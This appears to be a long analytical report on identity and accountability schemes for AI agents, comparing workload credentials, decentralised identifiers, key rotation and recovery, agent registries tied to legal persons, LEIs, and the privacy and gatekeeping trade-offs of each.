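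Companies that know each other can use SPIFFE federation, in which they exchange the keys needed to check each other's credentials. A payer and a supplier that do business every month could reasonably set this up once. But Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that federation does not extend to an open market, where agents from many companies meet without prior arrangement.

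*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several may agree on common rules, or the agents may interact openly with no central authority. The further a company moves from the first case, the less it can control by itself. Workload identity works very well in the first case and adequately in the second. In the third, strangers also need some other way to find out whose agent they are dealing with.

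*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that MCP now identifies agent clients by a web address they control. This lets a service recognise a client it has never dealt with. However, the address is a lasting public name, which short-lived credentials were supposed to make unnecessary, and somebody else could hold the domain next year.

An agent that uses different protocols can also end up with several unconnected identities. *AIP* gives the example of an agent that uses a SPIFFE credential to call a tool through MCP. The same agent publishes an agent card to describe itself to other agents under the A2A communication protocol, but nothing links that card to the SPIFFE credential.

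If the supplier rents its invoicing agent from a software firm, a workload credential alone will identify the firm, not the supplier. Ni and Liu (2026) discuss extending WIMSE to bind an agent's identity to its owner's, which would help if the firm names the right owner.

A ten-minute credential also doesn't show the payer how many honest invoices the agent has sent, whereas an ANS trust index could collect that record under the supplier's domain. The best reply is that the payer should judge the supplier, not the agent. For an old supplier, the payer can check its own payment records. For a new one, it will need evidence from elsewhere, and the workload credential doesn't indicate where to find it.

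### Passing authority down a chain

Suppose the procurement agent asks a freight company's agent whether the goods have arrived, and the freight agent asks a customs broker's agent. Before releasing a document, the broker's system has to verify that the request began with Maria, that each agent passed on no more authority than it had, and that nobody replaced Maria's name along the way.

Token exchange works well for the single step from Maria to her agent. Over a longer chain, Reece writes, it does not let an outside verifier confirm that every step narrowed the permissions. One reason is that once the payer's server has signed a token in the usual format, the freight agent can't remove a permission from it without making a new token. *AIP* points out that this breaks the chain of signatures. Otsuka and colleagues add that services have no shared vocabulary for permissions. If one company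 has a permission called "read deliveries" and the next has one called "shipment.view", a computer can't tell whether the second is narrower.

The broker could ask the payer's server each time. Reece objects that this adds delay, fails whenever the server is down, and lets the payer see when and where somebody uses the authority. He therefore wants verifiers to decide from information they already hold. But a verifier that doesn't contact the server may not know that the payer has just withdrawn Maria's permission. Short lifetimes limit the damage, since a permission that lasts five minutes can't stay usable for more than five minutes after the payer withdraws it. Reece also wants verifiers to set a maximum age for their revocation data and to refuse requests when the data are older.

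One of his ten requirements, particularly useful for the $50,000 transfer, would let a company mark certain actions, such as payments above a threshold, as always needing a person's approval. No agent further down the chain could remove the mark, and each approval would cover only one payment to one recipient. An attacker who persuaded the agent to change the account number would need a new approval.

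Reece's draft lists requirements but no mechanism for meeting them. NIST points to work in progress, including a type of token that carries the original permissions along the delegation chain so that they are narrowed at each step. The gap is serious, but it isn't a reason to prefer domain-based names, because ANS also leaves delegation to a separate token.

### Agents that run for weeks

An agent that watches prices for six months needs its credentials renewed many times, but the platform does this automatically. The company has to keep its identity server running, because an outage longer than the life of a credential would leave the agent without a valid one.

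Maria's permission is harder to renew than the agent's identity. OAuth is designed for a person who is present to consent, and by the third week Maria may be on holiday. The company could give the agent a permission that lasts six months, but that would again be a long-lived credential. It could instead send approval requests to Maria's phone. A standard for this exists, but Otsuka and colleagues doubt that it can keep up with agents. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding people with login prompts until somebody taps "allow".

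For such jobs it may be better to give the agent its own small set of permissions, which MCP now supports. The price-watching agent needs to read prices and send a weekly message, and neither requires Maria's authority. The company would then have to record separately who is responsible for the agent.

*SoulAuth* (2026) raises a different objection, about long-lived agents. SPIFFE and WIMSE identify a workload, while *SoulAuth* proposes an identity for the continuing agent. A workload's name can last for years while its credentials change every few minutes, but the name refers only to whatever the company currently runs in that role, such as its procurement agent.

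### The platform underneath

The lasting identity in this design belongs to the platform. The SPIRE server signs every credential, and administrators decide which process gets which name. Anyone who controlled the server could issue a credential for any agent in the company.

A commenter from Hushmesh, which is working on a different architecture, wrote under NIST's August post that an agent inherits the trust boundary of the organisation that runs it, including its staff, key management and infrastructure. The commenter added that when agents from several companies work together, a verifier depends on all of those companies' platforms.

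A company can guard one signing server much better than ten thousand API keys in configuration files, which probably answers the objection for its own agents. This is less reassuring to an outsider such as the payer, who can't inspect the supplier's server or see which checks the administrators registered.

The payer would also learn little about the model. Otsuka and colleagues write that current credentials authenticate an agent's "container" and not its "content", such as the model, its instructions or its planned next action. SPIRE can check the software image, so it would detect a change the supplier made to the code inside. But many agents call a model that runs on another company's servers and load their instructions from a database. If the supplier switched to a cheaper model after its audit, the software image could stay the same, and the invoicing agent would keep receiving fresh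 credentials every few minutes.

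## Identifiers controlled by the holder's own keys

If the supplier lets supplier.example lapse, a stranger can register it and take over every agent name under it. A name made from a cryptographic key can't be taken over this way. The supplier generates a pair of keys on its own computer and uses the public key, or a short value calculated from it, as its agent's name. No registrar issued the name, so none can take it back or resell it, and a stranger who copies the name can't sign as the agent without the private key.

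In July 2022, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, adopted the decentralised identifier (DID) as a format for identifiers controlled by the holder's own keys. W3C (2022) compared the change to what happened with mobile phone numbers, which people used to lose when they changed carriers and can now keep.

### DIDs and verifiable credentials

A decentralized identifier (DID) has three parts. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example did:example:123456789abcdefghi. The first part marks the string as a DID. The second names a method, which is a set of rules for creating, looking up and changing DIDs that use it. The third is unique to the holder. A verifier's software looks up the DID and receives a DID document, which lists public keys for checking the holder's signatures. Whoever can change that document is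 the DID's controller, and the standard allows the controller to be a person, an organisation or autonomous software. A DID can refer to anything, so a company could give one to each copy of an agent, to each version or only to itself.

The payer can tell from the DID alone that the same party signed last month's invoice and this month's, but not who that party is. A verifiable credential can show who it is. An issuer, such as a company register or a bank, signs a statement that the DID belongs to the supplier. The supplier keeps the statement and shows it to the payer, who checks the issuer's signature.

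The standard is still changing. Version 1.1 became a Candidate Recommendation in March 2026, which means W3C wants developers to test it. It can't advance until a companion specification for lookups passes its own tests. That specification, Sabadello and Zagidulin's *Decentralized Identifier Resolution (DID Resolution) v0.3* (2026), was still a working draft in April.

### Four kinds of DID

The methods differ in how much they depend on anyone besides the holder. Two use a hash, the kind of fingerprint ANS takes of its certificates.

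| Method | What the name contains | Where a verifier finds the current key | Can the holder change keys? | What happens if the holder loses its domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did:key | The public key | In the name itself | No | Nothing, because there is no domain |
| did:web | A domain | In a file on the domain's web server | Yes | The new registrant can publish its own key |
| did:webvh | A hash of the first log entry, and a domain | In a signed log on the web server | Yes | The new registrant can remove the log but can't add to it |
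| did:plc | A hash of the first signed operation | In a central directory | Yes | The holder may lose a readable nickname but keeps the DID |

With did:key, an agent's name is its public key. This suits an agent that works for ten minutes, but if a thief copies the private key, the supplier has to abandon the name and notify everyone it deals with.

With did:web, the supplier can replace a stolen key by editing a file, but whoever controls the domain controls the identity. The file keeps no history, so a payer that never saw the old version can't tell that somebody has swapped the key. A did:web identifier is a domain name in another format, without the public log that ANS adds.

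did:webvh adds the history. According to Curran, Jordan and colleagues, in *The did:webvh DID Method*, each log entry contains a hash that links it to the entry before, and an authorised key must sign it. A stranger who took over supplier.example could delete the log or serve an old copy of it, but couldn't add a valid entry.

The supplier can also move the log to a new domain and keep its history, provided that the log's first entry allowed moves. ToIP's *DID SCID Method Specification*, which compares methods of this kind, nevertheless classes did:webvh as bound to a particular web server. The classification makes sense because visitors still rely on the old domain to find the new one. Curran and colleagues recommend that the old domain redirect visitors, but after a lapse the stranger controls that domain. Their draft also forbids lookup software from following redirects automatically.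 A payer would then depend on a watcher, a service that keeps copies of other people's logs, if one had copied the supplier's.

did:plc does without the domain. Bluesky's social network uses it for most accounts, and PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025) describes the mechanism. Each identity has between one and five rotation keys, ranked by priority, that can authorise changes. A central server checks the changes and publishes them in a permanent log. The server can't forge a change, because anyone can check the signatures. It can, however, refuse a valid change or, when two histories conflict, serve the wrong one.

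*Creating an Independent Public Ledger of Credentials (PLC) Directory Organization* announced that Bluesky is supporting the creation of an independent Swiss association to run this server. Mora (2025) shared the news on a W3C mailing list on 19 September.

### Changing a key

An identity of this type involves two kinds of key. The invoicing agent signs invoices with a working key, while an update key authorises changes to the identity. In did:webvh, the holder can commit to its next update key in advance, an option that Curran and colleagues call pre-rotation. A change of working key would then go like this:

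1. When the supplier creates the identity, it generates update keys A and B. The first log entry lists A and a hash of B. The private half of B goes into a safe.
2. In June, the supplier decides to replace the agent's working key. It takes B out of the safe and generates update key C for next time.
3. It writes a second log entry that contains the new working key, update key B and a hash of C. It signs the entry with B.
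4. It publishes the longer log at the same address. The identifier stays the same.
5. The payer's software reads the log from the beginning. It confirms that B matches the hash in the first entry and that B signed the second entry, then accepts the new working key.
6. The supplier destroys the private half of B and puts C in the safe.

A thief who copied A from the supplier's server in May couldn't have changed the identity, because only B could sign the next entry. Step 6 matters because a thief who later obtained B and broke into the web server could replace the real second entry with a different one. To prevent this, the supplier can appoint witnesses who must approve every change. Stolen working keys are a separate problem, because a payer's software may by default keep using its saved copy of the identity for an hour.

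Sporny, who edits the DID standard, questioned on a W3C mailing list whether a fresh committed key for every change is worth the trouble. He suggested that one offline recovery key might be enough, and warned that people with more keys to manage may guard them less well. Another view in the discussion was that the domain should be the only root of trust, so a holder who lost the domain would also lose the DID. That would be simpler, but it would give up the main advantage over did:web.

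### Recovering from a theft

did:plc works much as Sporny suggested. Suppose the supplier has two rotation keys, with its own offline key ranked first and its hosting company's key second.

1. At 9 a.m. on Monday, a thief who has copied the hosting company's key signs an operation that replaces all the keys with the thief's own. The directory accepts it because the signature is valid.
2. On Tuesday, the supplier notices the change in the public log.
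3. The supplier finds the last genuine operation and writes a new one that points back to it. The new operation contains fresh keys for the agent and the hosting company, and the supplier signs it with the offline key.
4. The directory accepts the correction, because the offline key outranks the one the thief used and fewer than 72 hours have passed. The thief's operation stays in the log, marked as void.
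5. The agent goes back to work under the same identifier.

Between Monday and Tuesday, the thief could sign invoices that would pass every check. If the supplier had not noticed until Friday, it would have been too late to reverse the change. If the thief had copied the offline key, they would have outranked everyone else.

Most Bluesky users couldn't make this recovery by themselves. By default, the hosting provider holds the only rotation key, and AT Protocol's *account recovery* advises most people to leave it that way. A user who adds their own key, ranked first, can move to another host without the old one's help. They also need a backup of their data, because the key recovers only the identity.

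### Versions built for agents

Few agents use these identifiers so far. *Re* (astral100, 2026), a public comment to NIST written mainly by an AI agent with a did:plc identity, counts more than 40 agents with lasting DIDs on the AT Protocol, the open network behind Bluesky. Some of them follow a useful community rule in which the agent publishes a record naming its operator, the operator publishes a matching record, and others believe the claim only if they find both.

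*AIP* uses its own identifiers instead of DIDs and sensibly bases their form on how long the agent will exist. A long-lived agent gets a name based on a domain, such as aip:web:jamjet.dev/agents/research-analyst. A helper that exists for one task gets its public key as its name. Changing the key would change the name, but a helper that finishes in five minutes doesn't need to change its key.

The domain-based names have a weakness that *AIP* understates. Each agent's identity document is signed with the agent's own key, which is supposed to expose a forgery if somebody hijacks the domain. But the document also contains the public key used to check the signature, so a hijacker could publish a new document with a new public key and sign it with the matching private key. The check would pass unless the verifier remembered the old key. *AIP*'s software rejected all 600 attacks in its tests, but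 none of them involved a hijacked domain.

The NANDA index, from a project led by MIT researchers, is a directory for finding agents. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) describes index entries of 120 bytes or less, each pointing to a longer document that lists the agent's addresses and abilities. The agent's operator can update that document without changing the index, and issuers sign its claims as verifiable credentials that may last less than five minutes. NANDA accepts DIDs, but it also has short names such as @agentx and @company:shop. Somebody has to assign these names, so NANDA brings back a registry for anyone who wants a readable one.

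KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, uses DIDs to name agents and verifiable credentials to record what a person has allowed an agent to do. Vouched, a company that sells identity checks, donated it to an industry group in March 2026. According to Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), demonstrations have shown agents making purchases while the shop verified the agent, the buyer and the buyer's permission. There are three levels of conformance:

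- Level 1 works with the login tokens that companies already have.
- Level 2 requires DIDs, credentials for delegated authority, and a way to revoke them.
- Level 3 adds permanent audit records and management of the agent's whole lifecycle.

A payer told that an agent supports KYA-OS should ask at which level, because an agent at level 1 may have no DID.

### What the buyer of an old identity receives

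When the holder controls the keys, a registrar can't resell the identity, but the holder can still sell it. ERC-8004, a specification for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, makes sales easy because each identity is a transferable token. Customers' feedback is attached to the token's number, so someone who buys the token of an agent with three years of good reviews also gets the reviews, but not necessarily the software or staff that earned them.

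The blockchain records the token's transfer to a new owner, so a careful verifier could discount reviews written before the transfer. The seller can avoid this record by instead selling the private key that controls the token, or the company that holds it.

For the other methods, the buyer's position depends on the keys:

- did:key: the buyer gets a copy of the private key and can never be sure that the seller didn't keep another.
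- did:webvh: the seller signs a log entry that hands control to the buyer's keys. Curran and colleagues expect such transfers and want the history to survive them. To an outsider, the entry looks the same as an ordinary change of keys.
- did:plc: the seller replaces the rotation keys with the buyer's. If the seller signed with a lower-ranked key, it could use a higher-ranked one to take the identity back, so the buyer should wait 72 hours before paying.

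*Re* argues that an agent's memories should move with it to another host, but asks who owns them when the agent passes to a new operator. An invoicing agent's memory could include customers' bank details and their usual approval limits. A malicious buyer might value those more than the reviews.

A payer can ask for a recent credential that names the company behind an agent's DID. Someone who bought only the agent's keys couldn't renew that credential, although someone who bought the whole company could. This would work better than resetting the agent's reputation whenever its keys change, which would penalize companies that change keys for security.

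### Whether DNS and certificates can be adapted

The best-known argument for leaving the web's existing system behind is from Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrade or Switch*. They expect trillions of agents that move between servers, start helpers and deal with strangers in milliseconds. They give four main reasons to doubt that DNS and certificates can cope:

- Some internet providers store old DNS records for so long that a change can take 24 to 48 hours to reach everyone.
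- A CA can issue a certificate in under a minute, but withdrawing one takes longer than a misbehaving agent needs to do harm.
- A certificate for a domain is no evidence of how an agent behaves.
- An agent whose name is part of a platform's domain can't leave the platform without losing its name.

They think engineers could upgrade much of the existing system. DNS servers could push out changes immediately, and DNS records could include signed descriptions of an agent's abilities. They estimate that the upgrades would take 12 to 18 months and a new system three to five years. The new system would also split trust among many authorities. More than 150 DID methods already exist, so two agents might not be able to look each other up. They conclude that a mixture of old and new is most likely.

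The argument from speed is weaker than it looks, because an agent at its company's own domain already keeps its address when it moves. According to the paper, an agent takes between a quarter of a second and three seconds to complete an outside task, so saving a few milliseconds on a lookup would hardly matter. In *AIP*'s trial with a Gemini model, the model likewise accounted for nearly all of the 2.7 seconds that each delegated task took.

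The argument that certificates don't show how an agent will behave applies equally to decentralized identifiers (DIDs), because a key doesn't show that either. The argument that DIDs give holders more control is stronger, because even a company with its own domain has to keep renewing it, while a key never needs renewal.

### Lost keys and fresh starts

A company that forgets its registrar password can ask for a new one, but nobody can reset a lost private key. A did:webvh holder that commits to its next key and then loses it can never change the identity again. The usual safeguard is to keep spare keys. did:webvh lets a holder commit to several possible next keys at once, and did:plc allows five rotation keys, which a company could store in different buildings.

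That works for a careful company with a security team. Many small suppliers will probably let their hosting company hold the keys, as most Bluesky users do. A host that holds the only rotation key has as much power over the name as a registrar does. *AIP* notes that the payments company Block gave up its own DID project in late 2024 after people struggled with digital wallets. Agents don't need wallet apps, but somebody still has to look after their keys.

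A bigger problem is that new identities are free. Sporny and colleagues see a benefit in letting people have as many DIDs as they need to keep different parts of their lives separate. But a fraudster can also drop an identity with a bad record and generate a clean one in a fraction of a second, so blocking a key-based name does little to stop anyone willing to start again.

Payers could guard against repeat fraudsters by accepting only DIDs with a credential from an issuer that checks who is applying. A fraudster would then have to deceive the issuer again for each new identity, so the main defence would be the issuer rather than the key. This is better than distrusting new identities, which would hurt honest new suppliers. Payers could check an identity's age with did:plc, because its log makes creation dates public, but a fraudster could create a thousand identities today and leave them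 unused until they look respectable, or buy an old one.

### Unreadable names and missing issuers

An identifier such as did:plc:ewvi7nxzyoun6zhxrhs64oiz doesn't show who holds it. Staff who check one by eye will probably compare only the first few characters after the did:plc prefix. A computer can easily make the roughly one million attempts an attacker would need to match the first four of those characters in a supplier's identifier. Software can compare the whole string, but someone must first give it the correct identifier.

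The AT Protocol pairs each DID with a readable handle, which is a domain name. The DID's record lists the handle, and the domain's records must point back to the DID. Verifiers have to check both records because the directory lets any DID claim any handle. If the supplier loses the domain, a stranger can attach the handle to a different DID, and anyone who searches by handle will find the stranger, but a payer that saved the original DID will not be fooled. Handles in the Ethereum Name Service, which gives readable names to blockchain addresses, also expire and can leave records that still point to a former holder.

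*AIP* makes the most fundamental objection, which is that a DID proves its holder has a key, but a verifier still needs some outside reason to trust the holder, and that brings back the central authorities DIDs were supposed to replace. Curran and colleagues' own example supports this. An importer's software looks up credentials about a mining company to check whether to trust its paperwork. One credential comes from a company register that the importer knows. Another comes from an unfamiliar mining authority, so the software looks up who vouches for that authority and finds a government that the importer recognises.

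A payer and supplier who already know each other don't need a central issuer, because they can exchange DIDs when they sign a contract, just as they exchange bank details. The arrangement would still work if either of them later lost a domain, and a look-alike domain would not help an attacker. Strangers still need a central issuer, but it has less power than a domain registry. A company register, for example, can refuse to confirm that a DID belongs to the supplier, or withdraw its confirmation, but it can't give the DID to somebody else.

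## Registering the person or company behind an agent

If an invoicing agent defrauds a payer of $50,000 and its operator then deletes the agent, the payer still has the agent's domain name or public key but has nobody to sue. Anyone can copy, rename or delete software, but a company is harder to get rid of because it has a bank account, an address and creditors, and a court can order it to pay. The registry design therefore ties each agent to a legal person, a human or organisation that can own property, sign contracts and be sued.

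GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the foundation that oversees the LEI codes for organisations, concludes that existing law can assign responsibility for what agents do. However, companies lack a practical way to prove who authorised an agent and how far its authority went. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the examples of an agent that books a trip over its user's budget and one that buys something the user told it not to buy. To decide who should bear the cost, somebody has to find out which parties took part and what authority each had.

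### The licence-plate proposal

Hadfield and colleagues published their version of the design on 27 August 2026, after a workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Under their proposal, an agent must register with an independent registry and name its principal before it can get a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID). The registry can trace a PPID to its owner, as with a licence plate.

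A car shows the same plate to every camera, so anyone with enough cameras can follow it across a city. Hadfield and colleagues don't say explicitly that a PPID works differently, but their use of "pairwise" implies it. In identity standards, the word means that the holder has a different identifier for each party it deals with. If the supplier's agent used one PPID with the payer and another with a freight company, those two companies couldn't match their records by comparing identifiers.

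The registry would also hold a profile of each agent, with four kinds of information:

- Bill of materials: the models the agent uses, the tests that evaluators ran on them, and the company that provides the agent
- Principal: the legal person on whose behalf the agent ultimately acts
- Authorisation: what the agent may do and who approved it
- Context: anything else that matters in a particular trade, such as a short description of what the agent is trying to achieve

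A counterparty could ignore all this, confirm only that the PPID exists, or query parts of the profile. Hadfield and colleagues expect counterparties to demand more information when the stakes are higher, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to spend cash. An agent might have to disclose more to open a bank account, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. They think the scheme could start without a new law or government body, because existing standards cover most of the technical parts.

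### A payment and an investigation

Suppose the small supplier rents its invoicing agent from a software firm, and the payer uses the scheme too. A payment could go as follows:

1. The supplier registers the agent. The registry checks the supplier's company documents, then records the supplier as principal and the software firm as provider.
2. The registry gives the agent a PPID to use with this payer.
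3. The agent sends its $50,000 invoice with the PPID and a credential that proves the PPID is its own.
4. The payment agent asks the registry whether the PPID exists. For a $5 invoice, it could stop here.
5. Because the sum is large, the payment agent also asks for the principal and the authorisation. The registry returns the supplier's legal name and a note that the agent may issue invoices of up to $80,000.
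6. The payment agent finds the same company on its purchase order and pays into the account it already has on file.

Step 5 handles the look-alike domain better than ANS does. An attacker could register their own company and get a genuine PPID for it, but the registry would return the attacker's company, not the supplier's. The registry also identifies the right party when a supplier rents its agent. Like ANS, though, it relies on the supplier to report a change of model.

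Now suppose the payer receives a $400 invoice from a different agent, checks only that the PPID exists, and pays for goods that never arrive. The payer reports the PPID to the police, who obtain a court order and learn from the registry which company is behind it. The registry can also tell them that the company holds thirty other PPIDs, each for a different customer. The customers couldn't have discovered this by comparing identifiers, because each saw a different one. The police can then warn the other customers and ask a bank to freeze the company's account. This works even if the agent has deleted itself or started copies, as long as the registry has tied every copy to the same company.

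Hadfield and colleagues are not entirely clear about who may ask for the name. In one passage, counterparties trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary". In another, a neutral third party holds the sensitive data and discloses it only through due process of law, after an agent has caused harm. The pseudonym would protect nobody if any counterparty could get the name by asking, but a payer who has lost $400 may decide that a court order isn't worth the trouble.

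Tracing an agent to its principal can also lead only to a shell company. Fraudsters already use these, and some future companies may have no human managers at all. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill from President Javier Milei to allow companies owned by humans but run only by agents. Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that legal personhood for agents could let people escape liability by shifting it to an agent. A registry that required only "a legal person" would accept a shell company or an agent-run company as the principal, so it would probably have to require a responsible human as well.

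### LEIs and their verifiable form

A registry of the people or companies behind agents could build on the existing Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) system. Anyone can look up the name, address and reported owners that go with an LEI, and financial regulators in many countries rely on the system. But quoting a company's LEI doesn't prove that an agent acts for that company, because an impostor can copy the code from the public database.

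The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is meant to fix this. *AGTP-LEI* (2026), a draft that applies LEIs to agents, describes a chain of signed credentials with GLEIF at the top. GLEIF accredits issuers, which give credentials to organisations. Further credentials can identify people by their role, so a finance director could sign an approval as finance director of a particular company. The vLEI relies on keys that the holder controls, much like did:webvh, but adds an outside issuer.

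| | PPID | LEI | vLEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the counterparty learn who the principal is? | Only if the registry discloses it | Yes, from a public database | Yes, from the credential |
| Can an impostor copy it? | The number, but not the credential that goes with it | Yes | The impostor would also need the holder's private key |
| Who can have one? | An agent with any legal person behind it | Organisations | Organisations with an LEI, and people with roles in them |
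| Use for agents so far | A proposal | An optional field in the April draft of ANS | Prototypes |

The vLEI identifies the company and its staff, so a further credential is needed to link the agent to them. GLEIF's working paper proposes an Agent Mandate Credential, with which an agent could prove whom it represents and what it may do. The paper also points out that agents will often work in groups on short jobs, and that companies may have to issue and withdraw mandates "on the fly". A system that requires an outside issuer at every step could not keep up. It would make more sense for an accredited issuer to check the company once, and for the company to sign its own agents' mandates.

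The technology is at an early stage. GLEIF describes Agent-Anchor, which binds an organisation's credentials to an automated agent, as a prototype. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reports on a test by GLEIF and the Bank for International Settlements, but that test addressed the repeated identity checks businesses face when they open accounts abroad, not the identification of agents.

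### How many LEIs have lapsed

An LEI holder should renew the code every year, and the issuer then rechecks the company's details. Many holders let the code lapse. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) counts 1,187,480 lapsed LEIs in July 2026, which is 35% of all records, or 38% excluding organisations that no longer exist.

Renewal rates differ widely between countries. According to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), the renewal rate in Japan was 89.8% in the second quarter, while in China 97.8% of holders failed to renew. LEI Worldwide, a company that sells LEIs, calculated from GLEIF's April statistics that 60% of LEIs had lapsed in the United States and 55% in the United Kingdom, but only 15% in India.

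Regulation seems to explain much of this. A-Team Insight reported in about 2019 that European rules required financial firms to renew their LEIs but did not require the same of many companies they traded with. In India, the central bank ties LEIs to ongoing banking obligations. LEI Worldwide suggests another cause, that providers in the US and UK compete to issue LEIs but neglect renewals. GLEIF's figures make this hard to believe for the US, which has the second most concentrated market among those it compares. China has the most concentrated market and the worst renewal rate.

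The problem has persisted as the system has matured. A-Team Insight reported a lapsed share of 26%, down from 30% a year earlier, although it may have calculated the share differently.

A lapsed LEI still refers to the same company, so the only problem is that its details may be out of date. But the figures are a bad sign for any scheme that expects holders to renew a registration without some other incentive. A payer that refused every agent with a lapsed LEI would turn away six in ten American holders, while one that accepted them would rely on details that nobody had checked for more than a year. Agent registrations might lapse less often, because an agent that sends invoices every day would lose business as soon as its registration lapsed, whereas a company may need an LEI for only one trade. India's low lapse rate supports this.

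Renewal doesn't guarantee accuracy either. According to GLEIF's business report, issuers have fully corroborated the name and address in 87.9% of records. They have fully corroborated only 51.2% of the relationships in which a company names a direct parent with its own LEI, so the records are little help to an investigator who has traced an agent to a shell company and needs to find its owner.

### What an agent's identity reveals about its user

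A supplier that sends invoices wants customers to know who it is, but a person who sends an agent to find a doctor or a new job may not want to be identified. Flanagan mentions people who use agents because of a disability, to look for affordable housing, or to work out whether they can afford to retire. If services could link several agents' activities to one another and to the person behind them, they could assemble a detailed picture of that person's life.

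Websites can already track which pages somebody visits. An agent's requests may also show what the person wants and which decisions they are willing to delegate. In Flanagan's example, a website learns fairly little from knowing that someone visited several airline sites. It would learn far more from the person's instructions to their agent, which are to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company in that transaction needs all of these details, but standards for tracing authority from agent to agent could make it possible to piece them together. The description of intent in Hadfield and colleagues' agent profile would be the kind of information that worries Flanagan.

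The risk grows if the registry has to certify that an agent is safe as well as record who is responsible for it. To judge a personal assistant, the registry might need to see its instructions and everything it has stored, including details of its user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. A government could run such a registry or pressure whoever does. In a country without independent courts, a promise to disclose names only through due process would offer very little protection.

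Some AI chatbot websites already leak information about their users. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 AI chatbots, including ones for health and legal advice. Of these, 21 sent the titles of conversations to outside tracking companies and nine sent users' exact prompts. Many also sent users' email addresses, which let the trackers connect a conversation with a person. An agent identifier that stayed the same across services would give trackers another way to make that connection.

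Pseudonyms offer less protection than they used to. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches public sources and writes a dossier on a person. On intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, AI agents matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read their own dossiers rated them as highly accurate and estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to produce one. In one case, the agent worked out a home address from the domain of a family's email address, kw23.ch, which encoded the street and house number.

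The experiment didn't involve PPIDs, but a shop that deals with a customer's agent could have similar clues, such as the delivery address, purchase times and the items bought. Two shops with different PPIDs for the same customer could match their records on the delivery address alone, because a pairwise identifier only prevents them from matching on the identifier itself.

### Who decides which agents get in

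Another objection is that whoever keeps the list of trusted agents can decide who takes part in the web. Most of this criticism has been about Cloudflare, which delivers and filters traffic for many websites and is a leading supporter of Web Bot Auth, the scheme in which bots sign their requests. In *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, Ingram describes Cloudflare's plan for an index of AI crawlers and agents that it would verify and approve.

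Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, calls signed requests the right long-term approach but objects to Cloudflare both judging agents and controlling their access to websites. Nemethi considers this dual role good for Cloudflare's business but bad for an open web. In Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, an engineer at Block welcomes signed requests because they let websites trust Goose, Block's open-source agent. However, a well-known company can expect to get on Cloudflare's list, and the critics are more concerned about developers who can't.

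Fortune (2026) reported in August that Cloudflare had launched a service that gives users a permanent web address as an identity for their agents, with an option to remain pseudonymous. The launch also included wallets that agents can pay from. One company could then supply an agent's identity, hold its money and filter its traffic.

In November, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) announced a coalition to develop standards for agents that act for people. Rijo notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) that the company did not name the members.

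Cloudflare has proposed a registry format that anyone can use to publish a list of agents and their keys, so each website could choose whose list to trust. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) says that "No single gatekeeper should control participation." Having many lists would help, but many websites will probably use whatever list their network company turns on by default.

The registries that Hadfield and colleagues propose would have similar power, because an agent that can't get a PPID can't deal with anyone who requires one. Competition among registries would weaken that power, but it would also let a fraudster refused by one registry try a less careful one, as Aas observed about certificate authorities.

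### Ways to reveal less

*Moving past bots vs. humans* describes a trilemma in which a system can have at most two of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. PPIDs aim for anonymity and accountability, so they need a central body to set and enforce rules. Cloudflare knows of no widely used system that makes the same party both anonymous and accountable.

For many purposes, a website doesn't need a visitor's name. Privacy Pass, a standard that Cloudflare supports, lets a visitor use a token to prove that they passed an earlier check. The website can't link the token to previous visits. Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day. A newer type of token would let visitors prove they have a good record with a service without revealing which user they are. TechSpot (2026) describes PACT, a related project with browser makers, as a way for a site to decide whether to welcome traffic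 without learning who sent it.

Rijo reports on another tool, the Hashed User ID, which lets a website block one abusive user of a shared agent without blocking the agent's other users. These methods could work well for a news site or a ticket shop. They would not help the payer recover $50,000, because the payer cannot sue a good record or a hashed account.

Chan and colleagues would limit identification to cases where agents could do serious harm. They suggest IDs for agents that handle money or contact people, and would attach a user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as critical infrastructure. Agents without an ID should still get access to services, perhaps with a limit on requests. A stricter rule would require IDs from companies and governments but exempt personal agents. After a crime, a court could still order a provider to name a personal agent's user. Either rule would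 spare most of the people Flanagan has in mind. But high-stakes transactions, such as opening a bank account or arranging medical treatment, are often private too.

With selective disclosure, an agent reveals only what the other party needs. The payer could learn that the invoicing agent may bill for up to $80,000 without seeing its other customers or its instructions. Chan and colleagues caution that whoever receives a user's identity can pass it on. Other parties could also start to demand more proof. Cloudflare notes that its own token system, which can prove that a visitor solved a puzzle, could later prove that the visitor owns an approved device, and websites could start to require that.

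All these measures leave the registry with a table that links pseudonyms to people. A thief who copied it could identify the people behind years of past transactions at once, and a public log of registrations could expose still more. Chan and colleagues name data breaches and legal investigations as two ways IDs could reach people who were never meant to see them. A registry could split the table between two organisations, so a thief would have to break into both, but a government with authority over both could order them to combine it. The registry could also delete links after a few months, which would limit the harm from a breach or an order, but investigators could not then trace a fraud discovered a year later.

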